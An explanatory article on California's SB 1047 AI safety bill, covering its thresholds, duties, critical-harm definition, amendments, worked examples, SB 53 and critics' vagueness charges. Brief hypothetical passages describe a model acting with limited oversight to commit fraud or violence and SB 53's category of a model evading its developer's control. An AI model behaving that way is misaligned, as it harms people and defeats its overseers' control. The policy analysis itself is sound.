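# Why SB 1047's sponsors and safety advocates called its harm threshold narrowly targeted

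## What SB 1047 was and who defended it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. It would have required companies that train these models to plan and test for "critical harm," the bill's term for mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain causes, and other harms of similar severity. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

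SB 1047 was a California bill, but it drew attention well outside the state. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill and was its chief defender, pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that its duties applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they had their offices. He and other supporters called the bill narrow and light-touch, while opponents called it vague and speculative.

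### From outline to veto

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, five in each house, according to the official history reproduced by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. The Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.

The bill changed considerably in the Assembly. The June amendments, printed on June 5 and June 20, dropped the earlier term "hazardous capability," which had meant a model's ability to enable critical harm. They also put a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a supervising board and called for outside audits of developers from 2028. A smaller round followed on July 3. The main August amendments came out of committee on August 15 and were printed on August 19, and a last set followed on August 22. The successive digests on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) page show that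 the Frontier Model Division was removed, a signed statement to the state Attorney General replaced a certification under penalty of perjury, and the start of the audits moved from 2028 to 2026. Most of these changes made the bill less strict, but the earlier audit date made it stricter.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, lists the same counts as the official history (CalChamber, 2024). Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49–15 and, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the Senate vote as 29–9, possibly because the releases went out before the tallies were final. Nine senators voted no in August, after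 the bill's terms had softened, compared with one in May.

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on September 29, objecting among other things that it looked only at the largest and costliest models.

### Which models the bill covered

The duties applied to developers of "covered models." A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that computing cost more than $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable estimate, based on average cloud prices on the day training began. These terms come from the enrolled text, the final version that both houses approved, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

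Since a model's training had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, the price of computing determined which threshold mattered. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the two thresholds coincide, because 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price then fell by half, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and a developer would have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

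From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, could have reset the operation counts by regulation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, explains that the agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have moved only with inflation. So no regulator could have lowered the dollar threshold to cover a company that trained its models for $20 million. But more companies would have crossed that threshold over time if training budgets grew faster than consumer prices.

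Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, could also create a covered model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Anyone who spent less took on no such duties. The original developer's duties extended to copies and lesser modifications, which the bill called "covered model derivatives." But read literally, the enrolled bill's definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave cheaper fine-tunes in neither category. The section-by-section guide describes derivatives simply as copies or modified versions of a covered model, which is probably what the drafters meant.

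The cost tests were late additions. The March text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. AI developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance, so the second condition could eventually have caught quite small companies. Wiener later announced the $100 million condition, telling an audience "we're not looking to cover startups," as Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. By June 18, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill in its own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the text included the $100 million condition, but the fine-tuning rule still had no dollar figure.

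The supporters' campaign website, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the bill as applying only to models larger than any that existed in 2024. The Assembly committee's staff wrote of models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

### What a developer had to do

The enrolled text set out a long series of duties, which ran from before training until after release. The main ones were these:

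1. Write a safety and security protocol before training starts. This document had to lay out the developer's protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut a model down. The developer had to follow it as written, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General.
2. Build the ability to shut down promptly. This meant halting the training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. Copies that other people had downloaded were outside the requirement.
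3. Test the model before using or releasing it, to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
4. Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and keep the model out of use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
5. Hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
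6. Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, was one example, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The bill also required developers to have cybersecurity protections and provide a yearly statement of compliance. It protected whistleblowers and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Attorney General would enforce the bill through civil suits.

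Most of these duties applied to every covered model, dangerous or not. Under the earlier March text, a developer could avoid most of the safeguards by making a "positive safety determination," a finding that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in its model. Later drafts renamed this the "limited duty exemption," and the Assembly committee's June amendments removed it. After that, the definition of critical harm determined which harms a developer had to look for, but a developer with an apparently harmless model still had to write the protocol, build the shutdown capability and submit to the audits.

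Supporters did not always update their descriptions as the bill changed. The campaign website still described precautions for models "self-assessed to be risky." Wiener's August letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, summarized the rule as a duty to test and, if the tests found a risk, to mitigate it. That summary describes the testing and safeguards fairly, but it omits the obligations that applied because of a model's size alone.

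### Author, sponsors, signatories and opponents

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or formally backs it. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces the bill. Wiener was SB 1047's author, Senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern were its coauthors, and it had three sponsors.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, often spoke for the bill and called it "light-touch, common-sense legislation" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, presented the bill as protection for the generation that would inherit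 the technology.

Teri Olle, director of the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, focused instead on market concentration and the power of a few large companies. When the bill passed, she said it was past time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power." After the veto, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, she blamed the industry's money. Someone could accept this case for public control over corporations without thinking an AI-made pandemic at all likely. As late as June, the bill had a section that closely fit her argument. It required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive discrimination. The enrolled text dropped that section but kept CalCompute. The argument that the bill was narrow because it dealt only with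 catastrophes came mainly from Wiener, his advisers and the campaign website.

Four professors gave the bill much of its scientific and legal standing. On August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support what they called the "bare minimum" of effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus at the University of Toronto, are computer scientists who have won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, directs its Center for Human-Compatible AI. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard and founded Creative Commons.

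Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The other main opponents were trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and some members of Congress. In a letter of August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that month's amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

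### Few developers, few harms

Supporters who called SB 1047 narrow could mean that it covered few developers or that it counted few harms. Wiener usually meant the first. His letter to Lofgren described the bill as "narrowly focused on the largest AI models," and the February release from his office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, had already said that the duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models. In late August he told Fortune (2024) that this was "a reasonable, light-touch bill," which describes the size of the burden rather than which developers or harms the bill covered.

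Both claims came up at a town hall that Bloomberg Law covered in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Wiener said the bill's scope was narrow because it applied only to the biggest companies building the most powerful models. Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with him, said those companies had to assess only the most catastrophic capabilities, such as making biological weapons. The campaign website combined the two claims under one heading, "Covered models", which listed both the $100 million test and the extreme risks that the bill addressed.

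The same site comes closest to calling the harm threshold narrowly targeted. After listing weapons of mass destruction and $500 million attacks, it called these "extreme capabilities" that models did not yet have, and said developers should start taking "reasonable, narrowly targeted precautions." The precautions are narrow in what they guard against, but the phrase doesn't describe how many companies must take them or how much work they involve.

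Neither claim supports the other. A law could cover only three companies but include every injury their products cause, or cover every software firm in the state but include only mass deaths. The objections to the two claims also differed. Newsom thought the focus on large models was a weakness because a smaller one might prove as dangerous, whereas Lofgren complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

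The supporters were largely right that the bill was narrow in which developers it covered, as the $100 million cost test shows, with two minor qualifications. Operators of big computing clusters had to identify and vet customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, even if the operators developed no AI themselves. And employees of a covered developer could report critical risks from any of its models, including those too small for the bill's other duties. The cost test doesn't show that the bill was narrow in which harms it covered. For that, the supporters had to rely on the definition of critical harm, which consisted mainly of a list of catastrophes but ended with an open-ended clause.

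## Which harms the bill counted as critical

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the final definition of critical harm in its enrolled text of September 3. A harm counted if it fit one of four categories, a covered model or a derivative of one had "caused or materially enabled" it, and none of three exclusions applied.

Because developers had to test for these harms before release, the definition mattered even if no disaster ever happened.

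### The four categories

The weapons category applied when someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and the result was mass casualties. It had no dollar figure. A radioactive device that closed a port for a year but injured almost nobody would not have counted under it, however expensive the cleanup. The bill did not define "mass casualties," which became part of the dispute over vagueness.

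The cyberattack category covered only attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems or networks whose loss would badly weaken California's security, economy, public health or safety. Unlike a power grid, a chain of clothing stores probably doesn't qualify, even if the theft of its customer data costs $600 million.

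The model also had to conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it. General lessons in network security would not have counted, even if a student later used them to black out a city. Attack code that a model wrote for a person to run probably would have counted, although the definition doesn't mention code.

A separate category covered models that act largely on their own. It had the same threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, plus two conditions. The model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision," and its conduct had to cause death, serious injury or loss of property in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime had to be one in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the soliciting or aiding of such a crime.

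Because the bill compared the model's conduct with a person's, no one had to decide whether a model can have criminal intent. Suppose a trading agent built on a covered model loses $2 billion through an honest mistake. A human trader would have committed no crime by making the same mistake, so the loss would not have counted under this category. The loss would have counted if the agent had instead taken the $2 billion from customers' accounts by fraud. This category had no infrastructure requirement, so it could also have included the theft from the clothing stores, provided the model acted mostly unsupervised.

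The last category was a catch-all for other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It set no figure of its own and did not require any particular cause. The drafters had reason to include it, because the other categories left gaps. If a terrorist used a model to plan the bombing of a dam, thousands of people might drown, but the attack would involve no CBRN weapon, no cyberattack and no model acting alone. Only the catch-all could have covered it. But because the category is so open, it is harder to call the whole definition a short list of specific catastrophes.

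The supporters' campaign website presented the critical harms as a short list. Its page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the bill "only addresses extreme risks" and listed cyberattacks and autonomous crimes causing $500 million in damage, along with the creation of CBRN weapons. It left out the catch-all and didn't mention that cyberattacks and crimes could also qualify by causing mass casualties. But it made the weapons category sound broader than it was by omitting the requirement of mass casualties. The plain-language *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* included the catch-all, but it too described the cyberattack and crime categories only by their dollar figures.

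### The three exclusions

The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The section-by-section guide explains that the bill concerned only "marginal risks," the danger a model adds to what already exists, and not "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable."

The bill also excluded harms that a covered model caused in combination with other software, such as a second AI model, unless the covered model had played a material part in making that software capable of the harm. For example, harm done by a hacking tool that used a covered model only to translate its menus into Spanish would not count.

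Finally, the definition covered a harm only if the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it. According to the guide, judges applying this rule would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it.

That reading is narrower than the words of the bill. If two companies released equally capable covered models and a terrorist used one to design a weapon, the public-information exclusion would not protect the company whose model the terrorist used, because another covered model does not count as an alternative source. But on a strict but-for reading, that company might still escape liability by arguing that the terrorist could have caused the same harm with the other model. The other company could have made the same argument if the terrorist had chosen its model.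 "Materially enabled" more naturally means that the model gave significant help, whether or not a substitute was available. The guide would not have bound a court on this point.

### What changed between March and August

Amendments mostly softened the bill's duties, but they did not steadily narrow or broaden its definition of harm. The table compares the March 20 text, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, with both the amendments before the Assembly privacy committee on June 18 and the enrolled text. The definition was final by August 22, when the California Legislature last amended the bill.

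| | March | June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between model and harm | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | Model caused or enabled the harm | Model caused or materially enabled the harm |
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million | Mass casualties or at least $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Same threshold; model conducts the attack or series of attacks, or gives precise instructions |
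| Models acting on their own | At least $500 million, from conduct that would be criminal for a person | Mass casualties or at least $500 million, from serious or violent felonies | Same threshold, from Penal Code crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Catch-all | Comparably severe threats | Comparably severe harms | Comparably severe harms |
| Exclusions | No separate list | Publicly accessible information | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find; other software; harms the developer did not cause or materially enable |

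In the March version of the bill, "hazardous capability" included what a model could do only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified it. The June amendments dropped both the term and that wording, but the enrolled text required developers to explain in their safety and security protocols how their tests dealt with the possibility of later modification.

The June amendments broadened the definition by adding mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories. Before that, an attack that killed hundreds of hospital patients but did just $50 million in damage could have counted only under the catch-all.

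They also removed the test of whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this test excused too much. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife."

The example is odd, since one robot with a knife would be unlikely to cause mass casualties, let alone $500 million in damage. But the same reasoning applies to larger harms. Someone might have argued that the bill didn't cover a model that burned down a town, because a person could do the same with a match.

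Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant the test to deal with information people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion for "publicly accessible" information. Its staff called the exclusion imperfect and worried that it would in effect give AI developers the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The staff also pointed out that information on the internet might have come from another advanced AI.

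The final wording partly addresses the point about AI-generated information, because covered models no longer count as alternative sources. It's less clear how the exclusion would apply once somebody had posted a model's answer on an ordinary website. The legislature also added the words "reasonably" and "ordinary person" after June, which narrowed the exclusion and so broadened the bill.

The but-for reading would have restored much of the test that the committee removed. If a court asked whether the robot's creator could have caused the harm without the robot, the answer would again be yes. The enrolled text itself makes it harder to exclude such a harm, because a robot that stabs people has caused the harm even if its creator could have used a knife instead.

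In June, the autonomous-crime category was narrowed to serious or violent felonies. California law lists the crimes that count as each. They are largely crimes such as murder, robbery and arson, and most fraud and theft is not included. A model that stole $1 billion without hurting anyone would probably have fallen outside the category. The enrolled text covered such thefts again by including any Penal Code crime with the required mental state. It also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight," which could apply to a model that somebody checked occasionally.

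Other changes after June favored developers. They replaced "enabled" with "materially enabled" in the definition, and added the cyberattack category's requirement about what the model must do and the exclusions for other software and for the developer's own role. Compared with the March version, the enrolled definition covered more deadly events but required a clearer link between the event and the model.

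### Four invented cases

Suppose a criminal gang gets precise instructions from a covered model, attacks California's power grid and causes $400 million in damage, with no deaths. The grid is critical infrastructure and the model gave the required kind of help, but the damage is below the $500 million threshold. The Attorney General could argue under the catch-all that $400 million is comparable to $500 million. That argument looks weak, because the legislature set a figure for exactly this kind of attack, and the figure would mean little if 80 percent of it were enough. The threshold would also have risen with consumer prices from 2026, reaching about $580 million after five years of 3 percent inflation.

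The blackout could count as a critical harm if it killed many people, since mass casualties would meet the threshold whatever the cost in dollars. The $100 million gap would also matter much less to a developer testing its model before release, because no test can show that a model could help with a $400 million attack but not a $500 million one. A developer that found its model could give working instructions for attacking the grid would have had to take the larger attack seriously too.

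Suppose the gang attacks a power company, a water system and a hospital network in the same month, and each attack does $200 million in damage. None reaches the threshold alone, but the cyberattack category included a "series of cyberattacks," so the $600 million total would count. The bill did not define "series." One gang's three attacks in a month would surely qualify. If six unconnected gangs used the same model to do $100 million in damage each, the total would be the same, but it would be hard to call their attacks a series.

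In the third case, a model gives someone a chemical weapon recipe that they could also find with an ordinary web search, and the weapon causes mass casualties. This harm fits the weapons category, but it doesn't count as critical because of the public-information exclusion.

Small changes to the facts could reverse that result. If the recipe existed only in scattered technical papers that a trained chemist could find and combine, it would hardly be "reasonably" accessible to an ordinary person, though the June wording, which excluded anything publicly accessible, might still have excluded it. If the model worked out why the person's first attempts failed and told them how to fix the problem, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the web search would not have supplied that advice. The exclusion was also limited to harms from information, so it would not have covered a model that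 ordered the ingredients or operated the laboratory equipment.

Last, suppose someone uses a covered model to make a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, and the candidate loses a close election. The video involves no weapon, and although voting machines might well be critical infrastructure, a misleading video is not a cyberattack on them. A person directed the model, and nobody died or lost $500 million. The remaining category, the catch-all, required a grave harm to public safety and security. A stolen election is grave, but it harms democratic government, and a court would have had to read the phrase unusually broadly to include it. The case for including it would be stronger if the video set off riots that killed many people. Otherwise, the bill did not cover the deepfake or most of the present-day harms that critics wanted it to address.

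### Thresholds in later laws

Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets the threshold for its central term, "catastrophic risk," at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and its dollar threshold was half as high.

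SB 53 also has no catch-all. The incident must involve a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Several of the invented cases would be classified differently under SB 53. The three attacks that cost $600 million in total would not count, both because they were separate incidents and because the total is below $1 billion. A $2 billion attack on the grid would not count if human hackers carried it out with a model's instructions, since the model must conduct the cyberattack itself. The bombing of the dam would not count either. SB 53 is broader in a few respects. A cyberattack does not have to hit critical infrastructure, and a model's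 escape from control is now a separate category.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities," into "catastrophic risk," much as they had replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" in SB 1047 the year before. They also exempted publicly available information and specified that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage. The committee's staff called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor."

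The bigger difference is that SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 sets no level of risk at which they must withhold one. Instead, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about the risk. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

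Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It requires large AI companies to develop plans for reducing risk and to have independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The act, Senate Bill 315 (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), had passed the legislature with broad support. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as modeled on similar legislation in California and on New York's RAISE Act.

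## How supporters answered the charge of vagueness

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, complained that SB 1047's terms could be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like," according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted a "huge gray zone" around what developers could legally do. Critics called the bill vague in its terms for harm, the care it required, the tests it assumed and the liability it created. Supporters answered some of these criticisms much better than others.

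### The words for harm

Wiener (2024) answered the "fodder for judges" complaint in one short paragraph of his July 1 *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that he had tried to make the language tight and clear, that any bill's wording could be improved, and that critics who found a term unclear should "suggest alternative language." He was inviting negotiation more than defending the existing wording. He didn't say how many deaths would count as "mass casualties" or what the catch-all for other grave harms might cover.

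Y Combinator had argued that courts could stretch the bill's definition of artificial intelligence to cover ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the bill's computing and cost thresholds excluded such software. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, replied on August 2 that the bill was "troublingly vague" and that the definition left "outputs," "influence" and "environments" unexplained. Wiener's argument was stronger, because a court would not need to settle the meaning of "outputs" to see that a program costing $5 million to train was not a covered model.

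The firm's letter didn't mention "mass casualties" or the catch-all provision. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, came closer to doing what Wiener had asked. On July 23 it sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a detailed list of amendments, including one to delete the "vague catch-all critical harm provision." The legislature kept that provision. Anthropic left "mass casualties" in its proposed definition and did not ask for a number to define it.

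That makes sense from a developer's point of view. A company testing whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't need to know whether the threshold is 20 deaths or 50. The number would matter more after an attack, when a court had to decide whether the attack counted. The catch-all is harder to excuse, because it left open which kinds of harm a developer should look for. Judges could have compared a new kind of harm with the listed ones, since the catch-all required "comparable severity." However, the enrolled bill also required them to construe the whole act liberally to carry out its purposes, which would have favored a broad reading.

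Supporters never fully answered the complaint about these two terms. SB 53 later set a specific number of deaths and injuries and had no catch-all, which shows that a tighter definition was possible.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The version of the bill that Andreessen Horowitz criticized required a safety and security protocol that would "provide reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As the firm complained, the bill defined this standard only by excluding "full certainty or practical certainty."

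In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the negligence standard of ordinary injury law. It requires the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with the headlights off has failed to take such care and must pay for the resulting injuries, but one who hits a pedestrian while driving slowly and attentively may well have met the standard.

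Reasonable assurance is about how confident a developer can be in the result, while reasonable care is about how it behaved. Suppose a company runs every sensible test and still can't tell whether its model could help build a weapon. It might have taken reasonable care, but it could hardly offer reasonable assurance.

Both versions also relied on the term "unreasonable risk." The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined this as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable," which is circular. In practice, deciding whether a risk is unreasonable involves weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it and the benefits of going ahead. If a model had a 1 percent chance of enabling a $500 million attack, the expected loss would be $5 million. A developer that could have removed that risk with $1 million of extra testing would find it hard to defend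 not doing so. Courts seldom have such exact figures, especially for events that have never happened.

The sponsors mainly argued that these standards were familiar. Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort liability, the branch of law that deals with injuries. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024), he also described the bill as setting "clear, predictable, common sense legal standards." The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists among the supporters' arguments that the standard resembles existing law.

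This was a good answer to the claim that developers would have to prove their models safe. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, for example, said the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption was optional, and it required developers to reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, which was a demanding standard but not a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) answered a similar letter from Caltech researchers, who called the required confidence "virtually impossible." When the researchers wrote their letter, the bill already said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

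Brookings also saw a drawback in the August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." The old standard probably demanded more of developers, but the new one had hundreds of years of precedent behind it. Brookings thought the likely result was "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment."

But a familiar standard can still be unclear. Courts know what careful driving looks like because they have seen many car accidents, but nobody had comparable experience with frontier models. Anthropic wrote that its leaders spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own version of a safety and security protocol, and still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. If the people who wrote a policy had trouble applying it, a jury could hardly expect the right level of care to be obvious.

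In *Guide to SB 1047*, a favorable reading of the amended bill, Zvi Mowshowitz admitted that reasonable care ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means," which is close to Y Combinator's complaint. But he regarded this as the normal way common law works, and preferable to a government checklist or to making developers pay for every harm regardless of care.

The enrolled text did give judges some help. It listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

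- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed that protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

Supporters could fairly say that this list of four factors was clearer than existing injury law, which has none for AI developers. The comparison with other companies is probably the most concrete of the four, but it would have let a small industry set much of its own standard. If none of five leading developers tested for a particular danger, skipping that test would look normal. A court could still have found all five careless, because the comparison was not conclusive.

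The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not mention care. Under a literal reading, a developer could break this rule even if it had tested carefully and missed the danger. A court might well have judged the risk by what a reasonable developer could have known, but the text didn't specify this, and the four considerations applied only to reasonable care. Supporters who described reasonable care as the bill's standard overlooked this difference.

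### Testing without settled tests

Lofgren (2024) made a more technical objection in her August 7 letter to Wiener. She wrote that AI safety science was in its infancy, that its standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped," and that developers had no standardized way to confirm that a system could cause critical harm. She also said the bill required companies to follow guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

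Her description of the legal duty was out of date. The Institute for Law & AI, analyzing an earlier version, had listed implementing NIST's voluntary standards among the bill's safeguards. The enrolled text required a developer only to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies. Mowshowitz called this a weak requirement. A developer that studied a NIST recommendation but had a good reason to prefer another method could still have complied.

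Still, voluntary guidance can matter in court. Andreessen Horowitz warned, when discussing separate guidelines for open-source models, that courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable. After an accident, a developer that had ignored NIST's guidance would have had to explain why.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered a later letter from Lofgren and other House Democrats. Gandhi wrote that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance and that NIST had released some in July 2024. The first point was right, but the second needs qualifying. Wiener had already written, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* of August 11, that NIST had issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models but no final guidance.

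Wiener and Gandhi also relied on what companies had promised. Leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A company that has promised safety tests can't easily argue that testing is impossible. But the promises show only that the companies thought they could run some tests, not that a model that passed would be safe.

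Wiener argued more broadly that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never act. He said that a bill referring to outside standards and best practices could change along with the field. His argument doesn't settle how much clarity is enough, and it did not persuade Lofgren. In an August 19 letter, written after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and noted that the field disagreed over its scope and definitions. They no longer claimed that the bill made NIST guidance compulsory.

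*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, compares SB 1047 with earlier attempts to regulate new technologies. It argues that such laws succeed only if they combine technical expertise, centralized oversight and ways to adapt, and says the bill has several design flaws common to early attempts.

The bill dealt with immature science partly by not naming any tests. Developers had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, but they chose the method. Anthropic had objected to having to describe every test before a training run that might last months. The August amendments let developers record the specific tests before release instead because, as Calvin explained, testing can be iterative. This flexibility made the law less likely to lock companies into a bad test, but it also left them less sure whether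 a particular test would be enough.

Auditors would have had a harder problem, because the yearly audits would have started a year before the Government Operations Agency had to issue its binding rules for auditors and its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. They could have gone through the entire first year without either. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that both auditors and the companies they examined would struggle without standard metrics.

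Auditors would have had a written standard to check against, since the bill required each developer to write its protocol clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. But auditors would also have had to assess compliance with the bill's other safety duties, including reasonable care. The replies to Lofgren did not address this, which is probably the strongest version of her objection.

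### When the state could sue

In his July letter, Wiener reminded startup founders that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer. He called the liability in SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow" by comparison. Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue, "if and only if" the developer of a covered model failed to test it or to reduce catastrophic risk, and "if a catastrophe then occurs."

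The bill did not contain that last condition. Three weeks later, Anthropic objected that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred." Andreessen Horowitz added that the Attorney General could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted.

Anthropic wanted developers to remain liable. It argued that enforcement before harm suits mature industries with known best practices, but that in AI the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Under its alternative, large developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a catastrophe happened and a deficient protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share liability. Anthropic said courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot realistically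 prevent such misuse, whereas developers can train AI models to avoid helping with it.

The August amendments adopted part of this plan. They limited civil penalties against developers and removed shutdown and deletion from the named remedies. They also removed the perjury penalty, which made a separate dispute moot. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie, and Brookings agreed. Andreessen Horowitz had made the more careful complaint that company officers would have to swear to uncertain estimates of risk.

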